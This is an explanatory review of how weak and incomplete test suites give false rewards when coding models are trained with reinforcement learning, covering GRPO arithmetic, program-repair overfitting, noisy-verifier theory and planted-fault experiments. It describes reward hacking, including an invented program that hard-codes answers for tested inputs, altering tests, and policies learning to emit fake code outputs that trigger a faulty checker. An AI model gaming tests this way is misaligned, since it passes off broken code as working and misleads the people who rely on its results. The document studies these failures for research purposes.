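# Weak and incomplete test suites as a source of false rewards in training coding models

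## How tests become rewards and how wrong code earns them

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model produces outputs, an automatic check scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For models that write software, the check is usually a set of tests, which are small programs that call the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The code earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that reinforcement learning has become a standard way to train coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Researchers call the model in training the policy and whatever assigns the reward the verifier.

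Tests check only some of what a program does. A wrong program can give the right answer on every tested input and earn the same reward as a correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to write such programs. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, and much of the disagreement depends on where the tasks come from and how the training algorithm uses a passing result.

### From a bug report to a training task

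Many large task collections draw on GitHub, the website where open-source projects keep their code. They use pull requests, which are proposed changes, that the project's developers reviewed and merged. Each is paired with the issue it resolved, a written bug report or feature request. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a typical pipeline from Alibaba's model developers. The pipeline splits each merged change into the program changes, which become the gold patch (the reference fix), and the test changes, which supply the hidden tests. It then returns the repository to its state before the fix and packs it into a container, a sealed environment with the necessary software, along with a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail.

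During training, the policy is given the issue and the old code, but not the gold patch or the hidden tests. It writes its own patch, and the script gives the reward only if every test passes. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the fix. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must still pass after the fix, which guards against patches that fix one feature by breaking another.

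Before a task enters the collection, the pipeline checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the gold patch. Zhang and colleagues find that several widely used training collections rely on the same check. They point out that it establishes only that a policy can earn the reward, not that every correct patch earns it or that only correct patches do.

The only wrong program that the admission check runs is the old code, which has the fault that the issue describes and that the developers wrote the new tests to catch. A policy's failed attempt has a different fault, and the check never runs the tests on such a program. This gap is easy to miss because the tests do reject the old code.

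*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a wrong patch that passed its tests. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, creating a point on the plane with automatic evaluation switched off raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even when both coordinates were ordinary integers. With evaluation off, the function that looks for an imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true. The gold patch checks whether the imaginary part is zero. A patch from an automated tool called CodeStory instead skips the whole safety check when evaluation is off. This removes the reported error and passes the tests, but the library now accepts points that have imaginary coordinates.

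One more test would have exposed this patch, by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off and expecting the error. The old code and the gold patch both raise that error, so the suite would pass the admission check with or without this test, and the check cannot reveal that the test is missing.

Wang and colleagues also describe a shortcut that widens these gaps in testing. SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub issues which shares its format and admission check with the training collections, runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something that another test file covers.

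### Two errors, and two ways to commit one of them

A verifier can accept wrong code or reject correct code. A correct program or patch that the tests reject is called a false negative. Zhang and colleagues give an example from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, the code should raise an error when someone removes a permission that does not exist, but the hidden test also required an exact error message that was not in the issue. The model the researchers were training failed all eight attempts. After they added a sentence giving the message, it solved the task in seven of eight attempts.

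A false positive is a wrong program or patch that the tests accept. The plainest kind is an honest attempt with a fault that no test touches. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, print one from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. With the variables renamed, the model's answer was:

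```python
def get_positive(numbers):
    return [int(n) for n in numbers if n > 0]
```

The call to `int` is a mistake because it turns 2.5 into 2. The program still passes the exercise's original tests because they contain only whole numbers, which `int` doesn't change.

The other kind is special-casing: code that recognises the tested inputs, or the test run itself, and returns what the test expects without solving the task in general. Suppose that the tests for the same exercise try just two lists. An invented program of this kind would be:

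```python
def get_positive(numbers):
    if numbers == [-1, 2, -4, 5, 6]:
        return [2, 5, 6]
    if numbers == [3, -5, 8]:
        return [3, 8]
    return []
```

"Honest" and "deliberate" describe the form of the code here. The faulty conversion is part of a real attempt at the whole task, while the list of canned answers is not. The Qwen Team draws nearly the same distinction, between false positives that arise passively from gaps in the tests and reward hacking, in which an agent actively exploits the set-up. Reward hacking is broader than special-casing, since it also covers looking up the original fix on the internet or altering the tests. Hiding the tests makes special-casing harder but not impossible, since the issue may contain worked examples and the repository usually contains older tests of a similar form.

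Both programs above earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. But as the policy improves, the frequency of each kind of program may well change differently. A more skilled policy should make fewer accidental conversions to whole numbers, but it may also be better at working out what the tests contain.

### What a false positive does inside a group

Many of these training runs use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on the DeepSeekMath model. For each task the algorithm draws a group of answers from the policy, often eight, and runs the tests on each. It then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that answer did than its group:

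advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A policy update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In an example group of eight programs, two are correct, one is wrong but passes the tests, and five fail. Three of the eight rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each passing program, including the wrong one, gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each failing program gets about −0.77. With perfect tests, only the two correct programs would pass, so the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433.

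| Programs in the group | Advantage with the weak tests | Advantage with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| One wrong that passes the weak tests | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Five that fail | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The false positive changes the wrong program's advantage from mildly negative to strongly positive. It also shrinks the advantages of the two correct programs, because it raises the average reward they are compared with. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Zhang and colleagues use, don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs. In the example, the programs that pass would then get +0.625 and those that fail −0.375, whereas under perfect tests the wrong program would get −0.25.

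The update reinforces wrong programs most strongly where correct programs are rarest. If only one program in eight passes and that program is wrong, the formula gives it an advantage of about +2.65, twice what it got in the mixed group. On a task that the policy cannot yet solve, a single false positive is the only program the update can reinforce.

When every program in a group passes, every reward equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. If some of those programs are wrong, the group doesn't make them more likely, but the policy keeps whatever tendency it already had to write them. In the three runs that Zhang and colleagues made on unaudited tasks, all eight attempts failed in 20.7% of the groups and the rewards differed in 61.6%, which leaves about 18% in which all eight passed.

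### Why a small error rate can spoil most of the passes

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how many wrong programs the policy writes, so a false-positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of accepted programs are wrong.

Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct and *f* the false-positive rate, and suppose for simplicity that the tests accept every correct program. Then a fraction *p* of all attempts are correct passes, a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong passes, and the share of passes that are wrong is

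(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *f* fixed at 5%, 10,000 attempts come out as follows.

| Attempts that are correct | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

The tests are equally strict in every row, so the change in the policy's success rate alone takes the wrong share of passes from a minor problem to a large majority. False negatives would raise it further. If the tests also rejected half of the correct programs, the wrong share in the middle row would rise from 31% to 47%. In practice, *f* varies from task to task and from one wrong program to another, but the general pattern still holds. For any given strictness of the tests, a pass is the weakest evidence of correct code on hard tasks, which are also the tasks the policy can learn the most from.

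Stroebl and colleagues built on this point in studying resampling, which means drawing programs from a finished model until one passes the tests. Some researchers had hoped that enough attempts would let a weak model match a strong one. More attempts raise the chance of finding a program that passes, but they don't change the chance that the passing program is correct, because each draw comes from the same model and is checked by the same tests. Accuracy on each task therefore can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, however many programs are drawn.

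To measure the limit on resampling accuracy in practice, they drew at least 200 programs per task from most of their models on HumanEval, and at least 50 on MBPP, a second set of exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to judge correctness. Even with unlimited resampling, several weaker models would be less accurate than GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, was with a single attempt. Tasks with poor tests, which were common, accounted for most of this effect. More than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks.

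An appendix gives a simplified model with values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In it, 58% of the tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs on both kinds of task. By the formula above, about 4% of passing programs are wrong on easy tasks and about 63% on hard tasks. A single attempt is correct 56% of the time on average, and unlimited resampling raises that only to about 72%.

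Easy tasks yield a pass within a few attempts, so long searches happen mostly on hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best policy for all four models they plotted was to give up after at most five attempts.

They find that weaker models have a larger share of wrong passes, and speculate that these models understand the exercises less well and so write more fragile code. That may be true, but weaker models also make more mistakes, so they would have a larger share of wrong passes even if the tests caught every model's mistakes at the same rate.

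Findings about resampling also don't carry over directly to training, because reinforcement learning changes the model after every batch, while resampling leaves it unchanged. During training, the share of passing programs that are correct can therefore rise or fall. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that false positives would hold back models trained on programs filtered by weak tests, but they did not test this hypothesis experimentally.

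### An older form of the problem

Software engineers had the same problem about a decade earlier in automated program repair. Systems such as GenProg took a faulty program and a test suite, generated many small edits, and kept an edit if the tests passed. These systems used random search instead of a language model, but they accepted edits by the same rule now used to reward coding agents in training.

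GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches. They called a patch "plausible" if it produced correct outputs on every input in the test suite, and "correct" only if it removed the defect. Because of errors in the scripts that ran the tests, 37 of the 55 defects had no plausible patch. The other 18 had a plausible patch, but only 2 had a correct one, and weak tests account for most of that difference.

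Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues explain that this happens when a test exercises a defect in a feature and no other test uses that feature, so removing the code makes the failure go away. In libtiff, an image library, the system removed a badly written overflow check instead of correcting it, which reopened a known security hole. Such test suites had worked well enough for human developers, because a developer who understands the program does not try to pass a test by deleting the feature. An automatic search can produce such a patch because it checks only whether the tests pass.

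The team then strengthened the tests and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong, and after the team added two more tests, it found none. GenProg may have failed to find a correct patch either because its search space contained none or because its search was too crude to reach one. A language model is a far better generator, so the result does not carry over directly, but tests can still reward correct code only if the model is able to write it.

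In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues borrowed a term from machine learning in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, saying that such patches "overfit" to the tests. They ran repair tools on 998 faulty versions of six small student programs. Each program had two independent test suites, one for the tools to use and one held out. The median GenProg patch passed all the tests used to build it and 75.0% of the held-out ones (the mean was 68.7%). Patches built with more of the tests did better. The students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs.

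Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches that two newer systems could generate for 69 defects. The systems could generate no correct patch for 45 of the defects, and no more than four for any defect. Wrong patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. For the PHP interpreter, whose test suite was about ten times larger than any other in the study, the ratio was tens to one. Allowing a richer set of edits put more correct patches in the search space, but the systems often found fewer of them, partly because a wrong patch passed the tests first.

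### Three views of the harm

Everyone in the current debate accepts that wrong programs can pass tests, but they disagree about what happens when a policy trains on those passes for thousands of updates.

On one view, false positives only slow learning. If the tests accept correct programs more often than wrong ones, the updates favour correct programs on average, and a smaller gap between the two acceptance rates (Youden's index) only means that more updates are needed. The analysis behind this view, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Rad and colleagues, assumes that the verifier's errors are random.

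Test suite errors are often systematic, meaning they recur on the same programs, and this supports a more pessimistic view. A wrong program that passes once will pass every time it appears, so a policy can settle on it and collect the reward indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues report that Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false negatives mainly delay learning, whereas systematic false positives can stall it or make it collapse.

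The Qwen Team accepts that any fixed verifier eventually stops working, and treats this as a reason to keep improving the verifier. As the policy improves, it finds weaknesses in the tests. Developers then strengthen the tests, and learning resumes until the policy finds the next weakness. On this view, developers should monitor whether the verifier is keeping up with the policy.

These positions lead to different expectations. If false positives only slow learning, a policy trained on weak tests should eventually reach the same quality as one trained on strong tests. If recurring errors limit the policy's quality, the reward should keep rising after real correctness levels off or starts to fall. If the answer is to maintain the tests, stronger tests should produce measurably better models, and people or models should be able to write them at least as fast as policies learn to get round them.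 The outcome depends on how often wrong code passes initially, whether training makes it pass more often, and whether more capable models shift from honest mistakes to special-casing.

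## The view that false positives slow learning but do not limit it

A test suite that accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones is unreliable on any single program, but it is three times as likely to reward a correct program as a wrong one. If its errors are random, they tend to cancel out over thousands of training updates, while the preference for correct programs accumulates.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned the argument into a mathematical model of GRPO. In their model, verifier errors change only the speed of learning (its rate) and not where learning ends up (its fate), provided that the verifier does better than chance.

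### How the share of bad answers shrinks

In the simplest version of the model, each answer that the policy gives to a task is either good or bad. Let *b* be the share of bad answers. A good answer earns the reward with a probability equal to the true-positive rate, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects). A bad answer earns it with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between the two is Youden's index:

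J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that passes good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that passes bad answers more often than good ones has a negative J.

When GRPO computes advantages, it subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any reward that good and bad answers have in common. In a large group, the average advantage of the good answers therefore exceeds that of the bad ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

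This gap drives the change in the policy. The update can compare good and bad answers only if the policy produces both, so its average effect on the log-odds of a bad answer is proportional to *b*(1 − *b*). Converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability brings in the same factor again. With η for the size of the training steps, the result is what Rad and colleagues call the law of motion:

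d*b*/d*t* = −η × (J/σ) × *b*²(1 − *b*)²

As long as the policy produces some answers of each kind, everything on the right except J has a fixed sign, so J alone decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, the share of bad answers falls towards zero from any starting mixture.
- If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness and the policy only drifts with the luck of the sampling.
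- If J is below zero, bad answers multiply until they crowd out the good ones.

Rad and colleagues call the switch at J = 0 a phase transition because a small change in the error rates there reverses the outcome. They also derive a fuller version in which the good and bad answers each divide into many recurring, competing approaches. The sign of J still determines what happens to the total share of bad answers.

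The model has one exception. If the policy never produces a good answer to a task, *b* equals 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so nothing changes, however accurate the verifier is.

### A worked example

A verifier with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10% has J = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If 80% of the policy's answers are bad, then 18% of all answers are good and pass (0.2 × 0.9), and 24% are bad and pass (0.8 × 0.3), so most of the passing answers are bad. The rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.49, which gives an advantage gap of 0.6/0.49, or about 1.2. A perfect verifier would pass 20% of the answers, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a gap of 2.5.

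Learning thus runs at about half speed but in the right direction, even though more than half of the rewards go to incorrect answers. This is the best reply to the previous section's arithmetic about wrong passes. When errors are random, the direction of the update depends only on the difference between the rates at which the tests accept correct and incorrect answers, so even a large share of wrong passes does not by itself reverse it.

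As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues say that the number of steps needed grows as 1/J, so a J of 0.5 roughly doubles it. The exact slowdown depends on the stage of training, because σ changes too. In this example, the equation implies that the policy needs about 1.8 times as many updates as under a perfect verifier to cut its bad answers from 80% to 10%, and about 2.9 times as many to cut them to 1%.

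The false negatives cause the extra delay late in training. When almost every answer is good, the rewards from a perfect verifier hardly vary, so σ is small and dividing by it magnifies the signal from the few remaining mistakes. Random rejections of good answers keep σ large and prevent this, so the share of bad answers falls in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*². The ordinary kind of weak test suite, which accepts some wrong programs but never rejects a correct one, keeps the faster 1/*t*² decline if its errors are random.

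### A test with flipped rewards

To test the theoretical model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on the problem's tests, treated the pass-or-fail result as correct, and then flipped it at random with a chosen probability. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run and eight programs per group. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

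| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction. Every positive J improved the model, a J of zero left it almost where it was, and a slightly negative J destroyed its ability to solve the problems. (The collapse may owe something to answer length as well: Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote answers that ran over the length limit and scored zero, which would push J down further.)

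The experiment provides much less evidence about the endpoint. At a J of 0.7, the model was still 2.2 points behind the clean run when training stopped. The curves were still rising, so the gap might have closed later, but Rad and colleagues say they "remain agnostic" about where the runs would have ended.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-stage speeds, but those favour the verifier with only false positives, which did worse here. The early stage explains the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, the verifier with only false negatives fails about 96% of the answers, so σ is about 0.19 and the gap is about 1.6. The verifier with only false positives passes about 74% of the answers, and about five in six of those it passes are wrong. Its σ is about 0.44 and its gap is only 0.7. By the same formula,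 the order reverses once the policy solves more than half of its attempts, so false positives should do the most harm on hard tasks.

### Flipping a whole group at once

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, looked at the pattern of the errors as well as their rate. They trained Qwen3 8B, a larger and newer model from the same developer, on 374 of the MBPP exercises, each with three tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a small penalty for an answer that contained no code block, and each group held 16 programs. They flipped test results in four ways:

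- each result separately
- all the results of one program
- the results of one test for every program in the group
- every result in the group

They studied the last of these most closely, with three to six runs at each noise rate, and scored the trained models on 90 held-out problems using the unaltered tests. The clean runs averaged 0.890 over two evaluations late in training. The table gives the difference from that score in percentage points.

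| Groups flipped | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The measured loss stays within one point up to 20% noise and is about two points at 30%. It then grows sharply, and at 50% the average falls by more than 50 points, with very large differences between runs. The interval at 20% noise includes a loss of almost three points, so the study does not show that such noise is harmless. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, and the results could differ on another set of problems.

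Simple algebra explains this tolerance. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. In the previous section's group of eight programs, two of them correct, perfect tests give an advantage of +1.73 to each correct program and −0.58 to each wrong one. A flip changes these to −1.73 and +0.58. If the verifier flips 20% of groups, the average for a correct program is 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73, or +1.04, and for a wrong one it is −0.35. Both are 0.6 times the clean value. The general factor is 1 minus twice the flip rate, so the average update keeps its direction until half of all groups are flipped. This factor equals J, since both error rates equal the flip rate.

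Plesner and colleagues note that this argument is no longer exact once clipping takes effect. GRPO clips updates to limit how far one batch can move the policy, and beyond that limit a group with flipped rewards no longer produces the exact opposite of the update it would produce with correct rewards. They also left the penalty for missing code unflipped, so even at 50% noise the model was still being trained to present its code properly, and some of the measured improvement may be in formatting.

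Flipping each program's verdict separately did more damage than flipping a whole group's verdicts together. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score during training was 0.891 with whole-group flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training. It was 0.864 with separate flips for each program and 0.854 with separate flips for each test result. The last two settings had only two runs each, but the gap is what one would expect. In the group of eight above, flipping each verdict with a probability of 20% gives on average 1.6 correct passes and 1.2 wrong ones, so the ranking within a typical group is partly wrong. Whole-group flips at the same rate leave four groups in five untouched.

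This difference affects how far the main result applies to weak tests. A weak suite passes a few wrong programs along with the correct ones. That resembles flipping verdicts on individual programs more than flipping every verdict on some tasks, and when verdicts were flipped individually, a noise rate of 10% already lowered scores by around four points.

### Does the gap close with more training?

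The claim that noise leaves the endpoint unchanged is harder to support than the claim about direction. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The experimenters added computing power by drawing more answers per problem. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase helped less than the one before. The result does not rule out that a much longer run would catch up, because in Rad and colleagues' equation, larger groups of answers mostly make the updates less erratic, and only more updates move the policy further. It does show that drawing more answers per problem, a common way to add computing power, is a poor substitute for a better verifier.

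False negatives did more harm than false positives in that experiment, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found. A difference in task difficulty may explain this. Small models solve school mathematics problems far more often than Qwen2.5-3B solved its programming problems, and the formula for the advantage gap implies that false negatives are more harmful than false positives on tasks that the policy usually gets right.

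The theory also predicts a lower final success rate in a common training setting. Many developers add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues switched it off in their experiment. With the penalty on, the policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty, and noise weakens the effect of the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that for a fixed penalty the final success rate is strictly lower under random noise than under clean rewards, however long training lasts.

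The measured losses vary widely between models. When trained with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 40%, Qwen3-4B reached 24.9% accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 52.2% with clean rewards. Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points under the same noise. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that these runs had a fixed budget and no clipping, and that restoring clipping in a short trial recovered about six points. Part of the damage therefore comes from the training set-up.

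The choice of model matters in other experiments too. In work described by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Another study in the survey found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so some of the apparent tolerance of noise may come from those models rather than the method.

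### Correcting the reward for known errors

If random errors only shrink the useful part of the update, a developer who knows the error rates should be able to restore it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do so. The first, which they call the backward correction, replaces the observed reward with one that is right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues use a correction of the same kind:

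corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

In the earlier example, with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 1.17, for a pass and −0.5 for a fail. A correct program passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A wrong program passes 30% of the time, so its average is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

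The correction requires both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J is small, because dividing by J magnifies random variation along with the signal. It also has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation undo its shift and rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this normalization, while El Mansouri and colleagues divide instead by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had.

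The second method, the forward correction, requires only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 10%, each passing answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each failing answer a weight of −0.9. A correct answer then averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, whatever the false-positive rate is. A wrong answer averages the false-positive rate minus 0.9, which equals −J and is below zero whenever the verifier is better than chance. The average update therefore points in the right direction even if the false-positive rate is unknown.

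To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. In mathematics, with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the two corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

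The forward correction does almost nothing to help with a weak test suite. If the tests never reject a correct program, the false-negative rate is zero and the weights become 0 for a pass and −1 for a fail. These weights are the ordinary reward minus one, and GRPO removes that difference when it subtracts the average. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the corrections of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate, which fits the view that random noise only slows learning. But changing the learning rate cannot help the policy identify which of its passing programs are wrong.

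The backward correction does use the false-positive rate, but that rate is hard to measure for code. To estimate it, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data, made wrong answers by altering numbers in solutions or inserting bugs into programs, and counted how many the verifier accepted. The mistakes a policy makes on its own may be harder to catch than inserted bugs. For programming problems, they used a learned reward model instead of tests. It accepted 53% of the wrong programs, and the correction raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for one small model and from 8.55% to 8.68% for another.

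### Errors redrawn at random

All the main results above assume that errors are drawn at random each time a program is graded. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a wrong program that passes once may well fail the next time the policy writes it. Plesner and colleagues likewise redraw their noise each time a task is repeated. A real test suite normally gives the same program the same result every time. If it accepts 5% of wrong programs, its overall J may be as high as 0.95, but the wrong programs in that 5% always get the same reward as a correct program.

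Results from mathematics suggest that recurring errors may limit learning. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained on wrong reference answers, which mislead the policy in the same way each time a question comes up. Their model did 8–10% worse than one trained on clean data. They also found that earlier studies claiming successful learning from entirely wrong answers had used data that contained some correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on errors of this type even when given the true error rates.

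Rad and colleagues, who studied random noise, acknowledge that incomplete tests introduce a systematic bias, and that rewards produced by AI models can do the same. Their equation allows the error rates to change as the policy changes, but their experiments hold the rates fixed, and they leave the changing case to later work. El Mansouri and colleagues, who also studied random noise, use one pair of error rates for every task and leave rates that vary between tasks to later work.

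Plesner and colleagues state that their flipped rewards do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. They also ran a small trial with less artificial errors, in which a language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at only 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising.

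## The view that repeated false positives cap or reverse learning

A test suite normally gives the same wrong program the same result each time, so its false positives don't average out over training as random errors do. The policy can shift towards the wrong programs that pass, which raises the false-positive rate. A suite that catches 95% of wrong programs at the start of training may catch hardly any of the ones the policy writes at the end.

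### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

To measure this effect, researchers need an exact verifier as well as the faulty one, but they don't have an exact verifier for most programming tasks. Egashira and colleagues therefore used arithmetic problems with three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can check exactly. They planted known faults in the checker, trained models on the faulty rewards, and tracked the models' true scores.

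The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. Training lasted 500 updates, each using four answers to each of 64 new questions, with no question repeated. With an exact checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct on 500 fresh questions.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
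|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

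Egashira and colleagues describe training as delayed if the true score lags but ends near that of the clean run, as plateauing if the score levels off lower down, and as collapsing if the score falls. They class the effects of random errors and systematic false negatives as delays, though that label is generous for one run. With half of its correct answers rejected at random, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

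The systematic false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 updates. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so the advantages shrank to zero and learning stalled. Some of the earlier improvement may have come from less random sampling rather than better arithmetic. Training tends to make sampling less random, and the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% when it sampled its answers less randomly.

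False negatives are less harmful because the policy can avoid them and still has to be right to earn a reward. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. But if a checker rejects every answer to some type of question, the policy can learn nothing from those questions.

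The pattern was the same across three random seeds, under two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" both earned the reward every time, but Qwen scored 64.3% after training with "Certainly" and 0.6% after training with "python". The scores differed because the two words usually appear in different kinds of answer. "Certainly!" tends to open a worked solution, and the policy learned to begin with it and then do the sum, mostly correctly. "Python" tends to appear in answers that contain code, and the policy learned to write a few lines of Python followed by an invented output. One such answer to the sum above gave about −33.05, when the correct result is 79.637.

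Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger, meaning the feature that sets off the false positive. They compute each answer's advantage using the exact checker, then average over the answers that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the answers containing the trigger

For example, in a group of four answers with one correct, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is about +0.58 if it appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears in two wrong answers. A positive value means answers with the trigger are better than average, so rewarding the trigger also rewards some correct answers.

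To test the idea, the researchers collected 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained 51 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the main outcomes.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
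| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, and the score levelled off. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start and tended to fade away if they were rare. The policy trained on "Reason step by", a phrase from the question prompt, ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. These are only trends, and 18 of the runs ended early, some because collapsing models wrote very long answers.

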